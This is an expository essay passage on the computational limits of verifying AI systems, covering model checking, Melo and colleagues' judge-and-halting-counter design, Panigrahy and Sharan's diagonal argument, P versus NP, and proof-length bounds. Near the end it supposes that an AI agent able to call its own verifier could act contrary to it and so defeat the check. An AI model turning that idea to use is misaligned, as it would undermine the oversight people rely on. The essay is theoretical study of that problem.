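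Model checkers also handle specifications such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Engineers write these in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. Amir Pnueli proposed using it for programs, as *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) recounts. No finite run can violate the specification about requests, because the answer might still come. But if a finite-state system can leave a request unanswered forever, it can do so by repeating a loop of states, and a search can find that loop. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the general method, which pairs each state of the system with a record of what the specification still requires, then searches the graph of these pairs. The search eventually ends, either confirming that the system meets the specification or producing a run that violates it.

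Given enough time and memory, a model checker is a sound and complete verifier for finite-state systems. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for Turing-complete languages. *Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems* (2009) notes that even the most basic properties are undecidable for infinite-state systems in general.

Finite systems are hard to verify in practice because the numbers of states of their components multiply. Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ combinations. Clarke called the effort to overcome this "state explosion" a 27-year quest.

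### Gödel's theorem and finite structures

Incompleteness also disappears if a theory describes only one finite structure. Take the numbers 0 to 7, with addition and multiplication modulo 8, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 8. The full theory of this structure, the set of all sentences true in it, is complete because every sentence in its language is either true or false of these eight numbers. The set of true sentences of ordinary arithmetic is complete too, but no machine can recognise which sentences belong to it.

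A machine can decide whether any sentence about the eight numbers of arithmetic modulo 8 is true. It checks a claim about every x by trying eight values, and a claim about every x and y by trying 64 pairs. For example, eight calculations show that no x satisfies x² + 1 = 7. We can also write a short list of axioms which says that there are exactly eight numbers and gives their addition and multiplication tables. These axioms prove or refute every sentence about the structure. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them because it requires arithmetic in which adding 1 never leads back to 0, and modulo 8, 7 + 1 is 0.

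The same method works for any other single finite structure, although Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure decides which sentences are true in all finite structures. The total states of a computer, together with the rule that gives the next state, form such a structure. In its theory, "the computer never halts" becomes a long but finite statement that the computer has not halted after one step, after two steps, and so on up to N steps.

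Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use this point against the philosopher J. R. Lucas in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook. Lucas argued in 1961 that machines are inferior to human minds because Gödel's theorem limits them. Russell and Norvig reply that Turing machines are infinite but computers are finite, so any computer can be described as a "(very large) system in propositional logic", to which the theorem doesn't apply. Propositional logic combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not", and cannot express statements about all numbers. A computer can decide any question in it by trying every combination of true and false for the simple statements.

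For the 3-bit machine without inputs, each simple statement could give the value of one bit at one time, such as "the first bit is 1 at time 0". With eight states, the machine must reach 7 within seven steps if it reaches 7 at all, so the statements need to cover only eight moments, which makes 24 statements for three bits. One formula can express the conditions that the machine starts at 0, follows its rule at every step and reaches 7 at some moment. The machine halts if and only if some assignment of true or false to the 24 statements satisfies the formula. For a machine with 64 bits, the same translation would need about 10²¹ simple statements.

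Russell and Norvig's remark applies to the computer itself, not to the theories people use it to study. ZFC remains incomplete even when a finite computer searches its proofs. But on a computer with fixed memory, `audit` can examine only strings that fit in that memory, so a long enough computation would settle whether `audit` ever does harm.

### Whether physical systems are really finite

Someone could object that memory isn't fixed, since people can keep adding disks and an AI agent could rent more storage. A physical quantity such as a voltage also seems able to take infinitely many values, so even a small device might have infinitely many states.

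Physicists have reasons to think that neither possibility provides unlimited memory. Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. If R is the region's radius and E its total energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass, the bound is

bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A one-kilogram computer that fits into a sphere of radius one metre can therefore hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. That is far more than any existing device holds, but it is finite, and it counts every state that anyone could distinguish, including different voltages.

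Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, makes a similar estimate for the observable universe since the big bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second. Lloyd applies this limit to the universe's matter and obtains a total of about 10¹²⁰ operations. That matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. He warns that the calculations involving gravity are provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of it.

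These figures describe the universe so far. In Lloyd's model, the maximum number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so the estimate doesn't rule out unlimited computation in an endless future. Verifying an existing system doesn't require settling that question, because the system has limited memory and people will use it for a limited time. If its owners add memory, it becomes a different finite-state system, and they may have to verify it again.

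### Language models with a fixed context

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account. If the weights stay the same and every calculation uses a fixed number of digits, the text in the window determines these probabilities. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible full windows. Because this number is finite, an algorithm can in principle decide whether any prompt and sequence of random choices could lead the model to write a given sentence.

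This remains true if the software drops the oldest text so that the model can keep writing forever. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably. That claim therefore doesn't apply to such a model, however capable it is.

An agent that can write files has a larger total state, which includes the contents of its disk. If it also uses the internet, other people's computers can affect what it does. A verifier can treat whatever those computers send as arbitrary input instead of modeling them. This assumption is safe, but it may lead the verifier to report violations that would never occur in practice.

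### Forcing an AI system to halt

Melo and colleagues use the finite case to propose a design for AI systems. They begin with feed-forward networks, which pass their input through a fixed series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions, and so always finish. If the input has L bits, we can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each result. Alignment, in the sense of always satisfying the judge, is therefore decidable. But even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ pictures. Melo and colleagues call the exhaustive check intractable and suggest instead examining whole regions of inputs on which the network behaves in a simple way.

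Melo and colleagues prefer a design that runs the judge on each output instead of checking the network in advance. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts. For example, a network that is supposed to give the probability that a picture shows a cat might return 1.3, and a final step can cut this to 1. The whole system then satisfies the judge on every input, even if nobody understands the network. The design takes extra computation and produces some useless answers. It also needs a judge that always finishes and accepts at least one output for each input. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge that reflects what people want.

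A judge can't assess an output that never arrives, so it needs the system it judges to always halt. A language model normally writes until it produces a token that marks the end of the text. Nothing guarantees that it will produce one, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. But an agent runs the model in a loop that calls it repeatedly and feeds the results of its actions back to it. This loop may never end, even though each call does. A judge designed for single replies therefore guarantees nothing about the run as a whole, and a judge that waits for the final result may wait forever.

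Melo and colleagues say that the loop can make alignment undecidable. This strictly requires unlimited memory, since an agent on fixed hardware has finitely many states. But the loop removes the simple guarantee that came from the fixed length of the calculation. To restore it, they propose a counter for the whole agent, which forces it after a set number of steps into a final state that no later input can bring it out of. They also suggest giving the agent a goal that includes a penalty for running, which grows until it exceeds any possible reward. This seems a weaker safeguard, because it works only if the agent pursues that goal, whereas the counter works whatever the agent is trying to do.

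They go too far in claiming that if halting is decidable for a class of systems, other properties are decidable too. A counterexample is an addition program that gives a wrong sum for *a* and *b* exactly when a Turing machine *T* stops within *a* steps. The program halts on every input, but no procedure can decide, for every *T*, whether it always adds correctly. A counter that stops the program after a fixed number of steps avoids this problem, because the program can read only a limited amount of input in that many steps.

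A system can also be safe without ever halting. A pacemaker should keep running, for example, and model checking can verify systems designed to run indefinitely. A judge that checks each action before the agent takes it also works whether or not the loop ends. The counter is still useful for limiting the harm that many individually acceptable actions could do together.

### How large the finite numbers are

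The computer scientist Marvin Minsky presented the repeated-state argument in a 1967 textbook and immediately warned readers not to expect much from it. He observed that the number of states of a machine with a million two-state parts is a 1 followed by about 300,000 zeros. He suspected that arguments based on "mere finiteness" might have little significance. According to lecture notes from Complexity Explorer, he also pointed out that even a few hundred parts would take longer than the age of the universe to go through all their combinations.

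| Memory | Total states | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| 400 bits | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁰³ years |

A machine with 400 bits has more states than Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole observable universe. Faster hardware therefore can't make it practical to run a machine for N steps, unless the machine is very small. Melo and colleagues accept this, and say that designers should limit a system to something like 2⁸⁰ possibilities instead of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ that a million bits allow (only 125 kilobytes, less than many photographs take up). Even 2⁸⁰ steps would take a million processors 38 years at the speed in the table.

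Russell and Norvig use a similar enumeration to argue that AI is possible by definition. A computer with k bits of storage can hold only 2ᵏ different programs, so we could find the best one by testing them all. They admit that this might not be feasible for large k, but remark that philosophers deal with the theoretical and not the practical. Anyone deciding whether to release an AI system also has to consider whether such a search is feasible.

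The table gives the time needed to visit every state, but we can sometimes tell whether a machine halts without doing that. Suppose we enlarge the 3-bit machine to 400 bits, so that it keeps the remainder of x² + 1 after division by 2⁴⁰⁰ and halts if all 400 bits are 1. A number with all its bits equal to 1 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 8. A square leaves 0, 1 or 4, so x² + 1 leaves 1, 2 or 5. So we know, without running the machine, that it never halts if it starts at 0. The argument would still work if x could grow without limit, so the short proof depends on the machine's rule, not on its finite memory. For some other machines, no method can avoid an extremely long computation.

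## Halting with a time limit

A common view is that undecidability does not apply to finite computers, but intractability does, and that this is the limit that matters in practice. A verifier could settle every question about such a computer, but only with more computation than anyone could carry out. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues more generally for studying how much computation problems require. He argues that the difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of technology to be of theoretical interest, while the difference between finite and infinite hides distinctions people care about, such as that between finding a solution and checking one. The gap between polynomial and exponential growth, he argues, avoids both problems.

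Aaronson gives the example of a computer that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. If no conversation exceeds 10²⁰ bits, a finite table can list every possible conversation so far, with a suitable reply next to each. So we can't use computability theory to show that no computer could talk like a person. But the table would not fit into the observable universe, so its mathematical existence doesn't tell us whether anyone could build such a computer. Likewise, a proof that a verification problem is decidable may not tell us whether anyone could solve it in practice. For that, we need to know how much computation the problem requires.

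### A program that runs its own verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, adapt the diagonal argument to running times. Let V be a sound verifier for the question whether program p halts on input x within T steps. (They call such a verifier "accurate".) It may answer "halts in time", "does not halt in time" or "unknown". For any fixed T, we can write this program:

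```
contrary_T(p):
    if V(p, p, T) is "does not halt in time":
        stop
    else:
        loop for ever
```

Now run `contrary_T` on its own text.

1. The program stops only if V answers "does not halt in time". Since V is sound, it gives that answer only if it is true. So the program does not halt within T steps, whatever V does.
2. Suppose V gives this correct answer after t steps. The program then stops after t + c steps, where c is the cost of the few lines around the call to V. If t + c is at most T, the program has halted in time after all, and V was wrong.
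3. So V can give the correct answer only after more than T − c steps. If it has to finish sooner, it must answer "unknown".

If T is 10¹² and c is 50, V needs more than 999,999,999,950 steps. However V is designed, it saves fewer than 50 steps compared with running the program for the full trillion. If V takes exactly 10¹² steps, the program stops 50 steps after the limit and V's answer is right.

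The argument begins with a proof that the program doesn't halt in time. This proof is equally short for every T and relies on V being sound. Panigrahy and Sharan use this to derive a theorem about what people who trust a verifier can prove but the verifier can't.

They also give a version in which the program does halt. Suppose V always finishes within T steps and the limit is T + c. The program loops forever if V outputs "halts in time" about it, and stops otherwise. A sound V can never output that about this program, so the program stops within the limit, and V has failed to identify a program that halts in time.

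These programs are hard only for V. If V times out after one second and returns "unknown", the first program enters an easily recognised loop and the second stops almost immediately. A different verifier could settle both questions by running the programs for slightly more than a second.

The result also applies to the searches that model checkers perform. A program can be represented as a graph in which each point is a total state of the program and an arrow leads from each state to the next. The program halts if the arrows lead from the starting state to a halted one. A short text can describe an enormous graph, because it only has to specify how to compute the next points from any point. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for every T there is a graph of size T in which the halted state cannot be reached, and a proof of fixed length establishes this, but V must answer "unknown" if it runs for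 at most T − c steps. With the same figures as before, the graph has a trillion points, and V needs almost that many steps to give a different answer.

The halting theorem is no great obstacle to checking a program with a realistic time limit T and a known input. Someone who wants to know whether the program finishes in time can run it in isolation, which takes no more computation than using it. At a billion steps a second, a trillion steps take about 17 minutes. The check becomes impractical if T is far longer than anyone could wait, or if the verifier has to cover a huge number of possible inputs.

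### The time hierarchy theorem

Since a different verifier can settle each `contrary_T`, the theorem does not show whether some questions take every procedure a long time. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns answered this in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that procedures can solve more problems given sufficiently more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n².

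The proof uses a procedure that takes the text of a program p, of length n, and runs p on that text for n³ steps. The procedure answers "yes" if p has answered "no" by then, and "no" otherwise. Suppose some program q gave the same answers as this procedure and always finished within n² steps. Given q's text, the procedure would have time to run q to the end and then give the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. Aaronson describes the proof as a scaled-down version of Turing's.

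The same method separates polynomial from exponential time. EXP, the class of problems that some procedure solves in exponentially many steps, is strictly larger than P by the hierarchy theorem. It lies between PSPACE and NEXPTIME.

Deciding whether a program halts within T steps is provably intractable when programs have unlimited memory, because T is short to write down. The number 10¹² has only 13 digits, and each further digit multiplies the permitted running time by ten, so running the program for T steps takes exponentially long compared with the length of the question. Any problem in EXP can be translated into a question of this kind by changing a procedure that solves it so that it halts only if the answer is "yes", then asking whether it halts within its exponential time limit. A polynomial-time method for time-limited halting would therefore solve every problem in EXP in polynomial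 time, which is impossible.

Panigrahy and Sharan's bound is more exact, because `contrary_T` calls V directly and loses only c steps. It also applies to particular values of T, such as 10¹². The procedure in the hierarchy theorem has to disagree with each fast program on some input, so it must simulate them all, which takes extra time. The theorem also describes only how running time grows as questions get longer, and implies nothing about any particular value of T. But it proves that a single problem is hard for every program.

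### Machines with fixed memory

A checker can decide whether a machine with M bits of memory halts by running it for up to 2ᴹ steps, which takes a little over 2M bits of the checker's memory. For a machine with 1,000 bits, the checker needs slightly more than 2,000 bits but may have to run the machine for up to 10³⁰¹ steps.

In the regress of ever larger checkers that Melo and colleagues describe, the memory therefore only doubles at each level. Starting from a computer with one gigabyte, the tenth checker needs about a terabyte, which many people have at home. Some growth is unavoidable, since a hierarchy theorem for memory shows, for example, that n³ bits are enough to solve some problems that n² bits can't. The running time grows much faster. A checker with 2M bits may go through 2²ᴹ states, the square of 2ᴹ, so the time limit squares at each level.

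Halting for machines with fixed memory is in PSPACE because the checker needs so little memory. (The question includes the initial contents of the memory, so its length is at least M.) The problem is also PSPACE-complete. Any procedure that solves a problem with polynomial memory can be changed so that it halts only if its answer is "yes". Determining whether the changed procedure ever halts with that much memory then solves the original problem. Writing out this halting question takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time method for fixed-memory halting would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. One of these problems is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size.

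Complexity theorists are confident that no such method exists. As Aaronson explains, a computer can reuse memory but not time. Yet nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

The diagonal argument fails here because it would need an M-bit program that runs the verifier and does the opposite. A verifier that takes M³ steps counts as fast, but it may use up to M³ bits of memory, which is more than an M-bit machine has. The hierarchy theorems compare different amounts of the same resource, and Aaronson notes that diagonalisation alone no longer works for comparing two different resources.

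The computer scientist Ryan Williams partly overcame this problem in 2025. Today Headline's *New Proof Dramatically Compresses Space Needed for Computation* reports his theorem that any computation of t steps can be done with only about √t bits of memory. Theorists had believed for nearly 50 years that it needed roughly t. A verifier that takes M¹·⁹ steps can therefore run in about M⁰·⁹⁵ bits, though much more slowly. For large M, this fits into an M-bit machine with memory left over, so the diagonal argument works again. No verifier can therefore decide halting for every M-bit machine in M¹·⁹ steps, or in M to any power below 2. For a verifier that takes M³ steps, Williams's method still needs about M¹·⁵ bits, which is more than the machine has.

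The proved minimum time for deciding fixed-memory halting is thus far below what people believe is necessary. It is a little below M² steps, while the simple checker may take 2ᴹ. If M is 1,000, these figures are about a million and 10³⁰¹, although the first is only a rough indication because the theorem concerns Turing machines and large M.

### What depends on P versus NP

Whether a program halts within a time limit is a different question from whether it halts within a memory limit, and an unknown input changes the question again. The table shows what each question's intractability depends on.

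| Question | Simplest general method | Is it intractable? |
|---|---|---|
| Does some n-bit input make a program output 1 within n² steps? | Try all 2ⁿ inputs | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| Does a machine with M bits of memory ever halt? | Run it for up to 2ᴹ steps | Yes, if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Does a program with unlimited memory halt within T steps? | Run it for T steps | Yes, proved |
| Does a program with unlimited memory ever halt? | None | Undecidable |

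The first question is NP-complete, and of the four it is the closest to checking a system that quickly answers unpredictable inputs. If P differs from NP, then P also differs from PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP. But P could equal NP and still differ from PSPACE, so the second question could be intractable even if the first turned out to be easy. Since EXP is strictly larger than P, at least one step in the chain from P to NP to PSPACE to EXP must be a strict increase, an observation Aaronson attributes to Hartmanis. Nobody has proved that any particular step is strict.

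In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains why the methods used for halting don't settle P versus NP. To prove that P and NP differ, one must rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including strange ones that make no visible attempt to search for a solution. The only general way anyone knows to handle such algorithms is to simulate them, as diagonal arguments do. But a proof that only simulates programs would still work if every program could consult the same oracle, a source of instant answers to some fixed question. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that P and NP are equal with some oracles and different with others, so a proof that works with every oracle can't settle P versus NP.

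P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results in October, after trying its model on about 4,000 problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, noted that a proof of P ≠ NP was missing, "surely not for lack of trying". The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November didn't settle the question either, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's paper states this explicitly.

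Experts disagree about how close an answer is. Fortnow wrote in June that he did not expect a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. After the November results, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports.

Most researchers assume that P ≠ NP, but a proof that P = NP could have large consequences. Gödel anticipated this in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The problem is decidable, since a computer can try every string up to that length, but for n = 1,000 there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to try. Gödel remarked that if a machine needed only about n or n² steps, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice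 of axioms.

Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that even a proof of P = NP might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but nobody could finish running it on even a two-bit input.

### How far the likeness to undecidability goes

`contrary_T` makes its verifier fail in the same way as `contrary` does, and adding special cases doesn't permanently fix either verifier. But V fails only if it has to stop early. A verifier that can run for T steps, plus a little extra for the simulation, can determine whether any program halts within T steps, whereas no time limit is long enough to solve the halting problem.

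Better methods can also solve a decidable problem in fewer steps, sometimes contrary to what experts expected. About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis about 3SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for n simple statements to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the statements. According to the hypothesis, every method takes at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 1. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies relied on the hypothesis until AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026. Williams, who had long doubted it, told AFP that he felt vindicated.

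Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). The improvement is small in practice because √log n grows very slowly. For a million statements it is about 3.7, which leaves an exponent of about 270,000. Still, researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must take a long time to solve, and those arguments no longer have that support. Anyone who calls a verification problem intractable because P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE is also relying on a conjecture, though a much safer one. No discovery of this kind could make the halting problem decidable or time-limited halting solvable in polynomial time, because the proofs that rule this out do not depend on a conjecture.

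Another difference is that `contrary_T` must contain V or be able to call it, and must have time to run it. A system that can't call its verifier and is too small to hold a copy can't behave like `contrary_T`. Nor can a system that always shuts down after T steps if the verifier spends 10T steps on each question. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a verifier may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that systems with general abilities might well call the verifier. This seems plausible for an AI agent that can use the same tools as its developers, but the developers can often withhold the verifier.

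Some hard cases remain, however, even when the system has no access to its verifier. Reductions show that problems that don't involve a verifier can be as hard as time-limited halting. For example, chess on an n-by-n board is EXP-complete if the rules set no limit on the number of moves, so no polynomial-time method can decide who wins from every position. A system that never refers to its verifier could be just as hard to check if its behaviour depended on the answer to such a problem.

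## How long a proof of safety might have to be

A short proof can replace a computation that nobody could finish, as the argument about remainders did for the 400-bit machine. But a proof is useful only if it is short enough to find and write down, and Gödel's 1931 theorems are about whether a proof exists at all, however long. Logicians have since studied a finite version of incompleteness, which concerns how long the shortest proof of a statement has to be.

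### Gödel's question to von Neumann

Gödel raised this question in a letter to von Neumann in March 1956. The letter came to light only around 1989, long after others had formulated P versus NP, according to *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2010).

In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), Gödel defined φ(n) as the number of steps the best possible machine needs to determine whether the hardest formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols. He stated that φ(n) is at least kn for some constant k, and asked how much faster it grows.

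Let φ(n) be the number of steps a machine needs to decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Gödel wrote that if φ(n) grew only like kn or kn², one could choose n so large that there would be no point in thinking further about a problem if the machine found no proof. If φ(n) were exactly n², a computer that takes a billion steps a second could check for a proof of at most a million symbols in 17 minutes. A verifier could use such a machine to look for a proof that a system is safe. If the machine found none, any such proof would have to be longer than a million symbols.

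Gödel thought such slow growth entirely possible. The proof that first-order logic is undecidable seemed to give no better lower bound than kn, and mathematicians had already found shortcuts of this size for other finite problems. For example, one can tell whether a number and some square leave the same remainder when divided by a large prime, without trying each square in turn.

*On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves Gödel's lower bound with another diagonal argument, which *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) outlines. Suppose a machine M always answers correctly within δn steps, where δ is a small constant. Let F be a formula stating that M does not accept F within δn steps.

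1. If F is true, M's run is so short that a proof of n symbols can describe it. So F has a proof of that length, and M should have accepted it.
2. If F is false, M has accepted a false formula, which has no proof.

M is therefore wrong in both cases. Buss also proved a bound of about n/log n for machines that can guess the proof and only have to check it. Neither bound rules out the growth Gödel hoped for. But Buss showed that the problem is NP-complete, even for propositional logic, so growth like n² would mean that P = NP.

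Buss adds an informal argument against Gödel's hope. Discovering mathematics is hard even for people and machines working together, and some of the hard questions amount to asking whether a statement has a proof of moderate length. A fast method for deciding whether such a proof exists would make these questions easy. AI has made it less certain that discovering mathematics is hard, although most of the problems OpenAI tried its model on before the October 2026 release were still too hard for it.

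### How much a stronger theory can shorten proofs

The length of a proof also depends on the axioms. In a 1936 paper, Gödel compared PA, which is about numbers, with a theory that also covers sets of numbers, then with one that also covers sets of those sets, and so on. He stated, without giving a proof, that each theory makes some proofs much shorter than they are in the theory before it. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement has a proof of length m in the stronger theory, while its shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than f(m).

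Gödel measured the length of a proof in lines. Andrzej Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved the claim for length in symbols. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem covers far more than Gödel's example, and Pudlák proves it in a few lines in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998). Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and let A be any sentence that T doesn't prove. Suppose that some computable function f limits how much adding A as an axiom can shorten proofs, so that whenever T + A proves a theorem of T in m symbols, T proves it in at most f(m) symbols.

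1. Take any sentence B. The sentence "A or B" follows at once from A, so its proof in T + A is hardly longer than the sentence itself.
2. If T proves "A or B" at all, it therefore has a proof below a length that we can calculate. By checking every string up to that length, we can find out whether T proves it.
3. T proves "A or B" exactly if T with the axiom "not A" proves B. So we could decide what that theory proves, and no procedure can do this for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

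No computable function bounds how much adding the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC can shorten proofs. This doesn't show that the statements people care about would get much shorter proofs. But it does mean that a system with no proof of safety short enough to write down in one theory might have one if an axiom were added. Pudlák makes the same point about P ≠ NP. Even if someone proved that it has no feasible proof in set theory, adding the axiom that set theory is consistent might allow a short one.

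### A search for contradictions that stops

The program `audit` searches for a contradiction in ZFC without limit, and ZFC can't prove it harmless. This version has a limit:

```
audit_up_to(n):
    for each string of at most n symbols:
        if it is a proof in ZFC of 0 = 1:
            HarmHumans()
    stop
```

For any theory T, let Con_T(n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The program is harmless if and only if Con_ZFC(n) is true. If it is true, even a very weak theory can prove it by listing every string of at most n symbols and confirming that none of them proves 0 = 1. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) note in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that the number of candidates is exponential in n. A string of 1,000 symbols fills less than a page, but with an alphabet of 100 symbols, the exhaustive proof for n = 1,000 has to cover more than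 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings.

Nobody could run this program to the end either. At a billion strings a second, it would need about 32 years just for the strings of nine symbols. A more realistic program takes a string of at most n symbols from its user, checks whether the string is a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and does harm if it is. It finishes quickly on every input, and it is harmless on all of them if and only if Con_ZFC(n) is true. Testing every input would take too long, so we would like one proof that covers them all.

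### Proofs within the same theory

In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that for every consistent theory T with enough arithmetic, there is a constant ε > 0 such that every proof of Con_T(n) in T has at least n^ε symbols. If ε were ½, a proof of Con_T(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols.

Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that the argument adapts Gödel's. Let D(n) be a sentence saying that D(n) has no proof in T of at most n symbols. If D(n) had such a proof, T could also prove that this proof exists, which would refute D(n) and make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, D(n) is true and every proof of it in T is longer than n symbols. But T can derive D(n) in a few lines from Con_T(m), for some m that grows only polynomially with n. Con_T(m) therefore can't have a very short proof, because D(n) would then have one too.

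Friedman asked whether polynomial length is enough, and Pudlák showed in 1986 that it is for a large class of theories, including PA and ZFC. A proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and T can define truth for formulas of limited complexity. Using that definition, T proves that its axioms of this size are true, that each rule of inference preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1. The argument takes only polynomially many symbols because it doesn't examine the strings one by one. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) adds that a polynomial-time procedure can write these proofs, so no search is needed.

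ZFC can therefore prove the limited search harmless with a proof whose length is polynomial in n. If we add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, we only have to substitute n into it, which takes about as many symbols as n has digits. For n = 10¹⁰⁰ that is around a hundred symbols, while a proof in ZFC alone would need at least 10⁵⁰ if ε were ½.

A theory can shorten proofs without proving anything new about the objects of interest. Gödel–Bernays set theory adds classes, which are collections that can be too large to be sets, but it proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZFC. Let t be a tower of n twos, which for n = 5 is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number of almost 20,000 digits. Let Con_ZFC(t) be the statement that no ZFC proof of t or fewer symbols reaches a contradiction. Pudlák proved that Gödel–Bernays set theory has a proof of Con_ZFC(t) whose length is polynomial in n, while every proof in ZFC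 has at least t^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0.

These theorems describe how proof length grows, but they don't give the actual length for a particular theory and n. In his post *Goedel's Second*, Friedman describes the state of knowledge about concrete figures for formal systems close to mathematical practice as "rather unclear".

### Pudlák's conjecture

Pudlák's polynomial-length proofs rely on T's own axioms to prove that those axioms are true. A weaker theory S lacks some of these axioms, so it may have no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). Pudlák conjectures that for every theory S there is a theory T for which S has no such proofs. A more specific conjecture is that this happens whenever T proves that S is consistent. If this holds, PA has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_ZFC(n), because ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

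Even when T is slightly stronger than S, S can still have polynomial-length proofs that T yields no short contradiction. Pavel Hrubeš showed that for many theories S, one can get such a T by adding certain true sentences that S can't prove. Hrubeš built these sentences for the purpose, but Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example for PA, a weakened statement of PA's own consistency. They also showed that their method can't refute Pudlák's conjecture for the ordinary consistency statement. In *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026), Hunter Monroe uses Hrubeš's construction to refute a criterion, proposed in an earlier version of the paper, for telling which additions keep the proofs polynomial in length. Nobody has a full criterion yet.

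A proof of Pudlák's conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP. Suppose that P = NP. Whether a theory T contains a contradiction of at most n symbols is an NP question, because the contradiction itself is the certificate, so some procedure would answer it in time polynomial in n. We could then construct a theory S whose axioms include every true statement Con_T(n), for every T, each padded with enough meaningless symbols that the procedure can check it in time polynomial in the axiom's length. A proof of Con_T(n) in S would only have to quote the axiom and remove the padding, which takes polynomially many symbols. But if the conjecture is true, no theory S has such short proofs for every T. Pudlák's own argument assumes only that NP = coNP, so the conjecture is at least as strong as NP ≠ coNP. Nobody knows how to derive the conjecture from P ≠ NP.

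Nobody has proved the conjecture, since P versus NP is still open. Monroe (2026) calls the conjecture "widely believed" in the 11 October version of *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*. Pudlák had compared such conjectures to the exponential time hypothesis, as assumptions researchers could work with until someone found a proof. AI models disproved that hypothesis in October 2026, so wide belief is not conclusive evidence. However, the hypothesis was more precise about running times than Pudlák's conjecture is about proofs.

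Jan Krajíček and Pudlák discovered that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that propositional logic has no best proof system, meaning one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system (Khaniki 2019, *New relations and separations of conjectures about incompleteness in the finite domain*). If the conjecture is true, every verifier built on a fixed proof system would need enormously long proofs for some formulas that another system proves briefly.

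Some weak proof systems have been proven to need exponentially long proofs for certain true statements. For example, resolution, which many automated provers use, needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Standard textbook systems can prove this in polynomial length.

Monroe has shown that busy beaver numbers would provide the hard cases. For each k, adding the true value of BB(k) as an axiom to a basic theory of arithmetic gives a new theory. Pudlák's conjecture is true if and only if, for every sound theory S and all sufficiently large k, S has no polynomial-length proofs that the new theory yields no short contradiction. Monroe further conjectures that for many theories S, adding the axiom that a particular long random string is random is enough. The proofs in S would then be exponentially long for almost every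 such string, so hard cases would be common, though they would still be statements about contradictions in theories.

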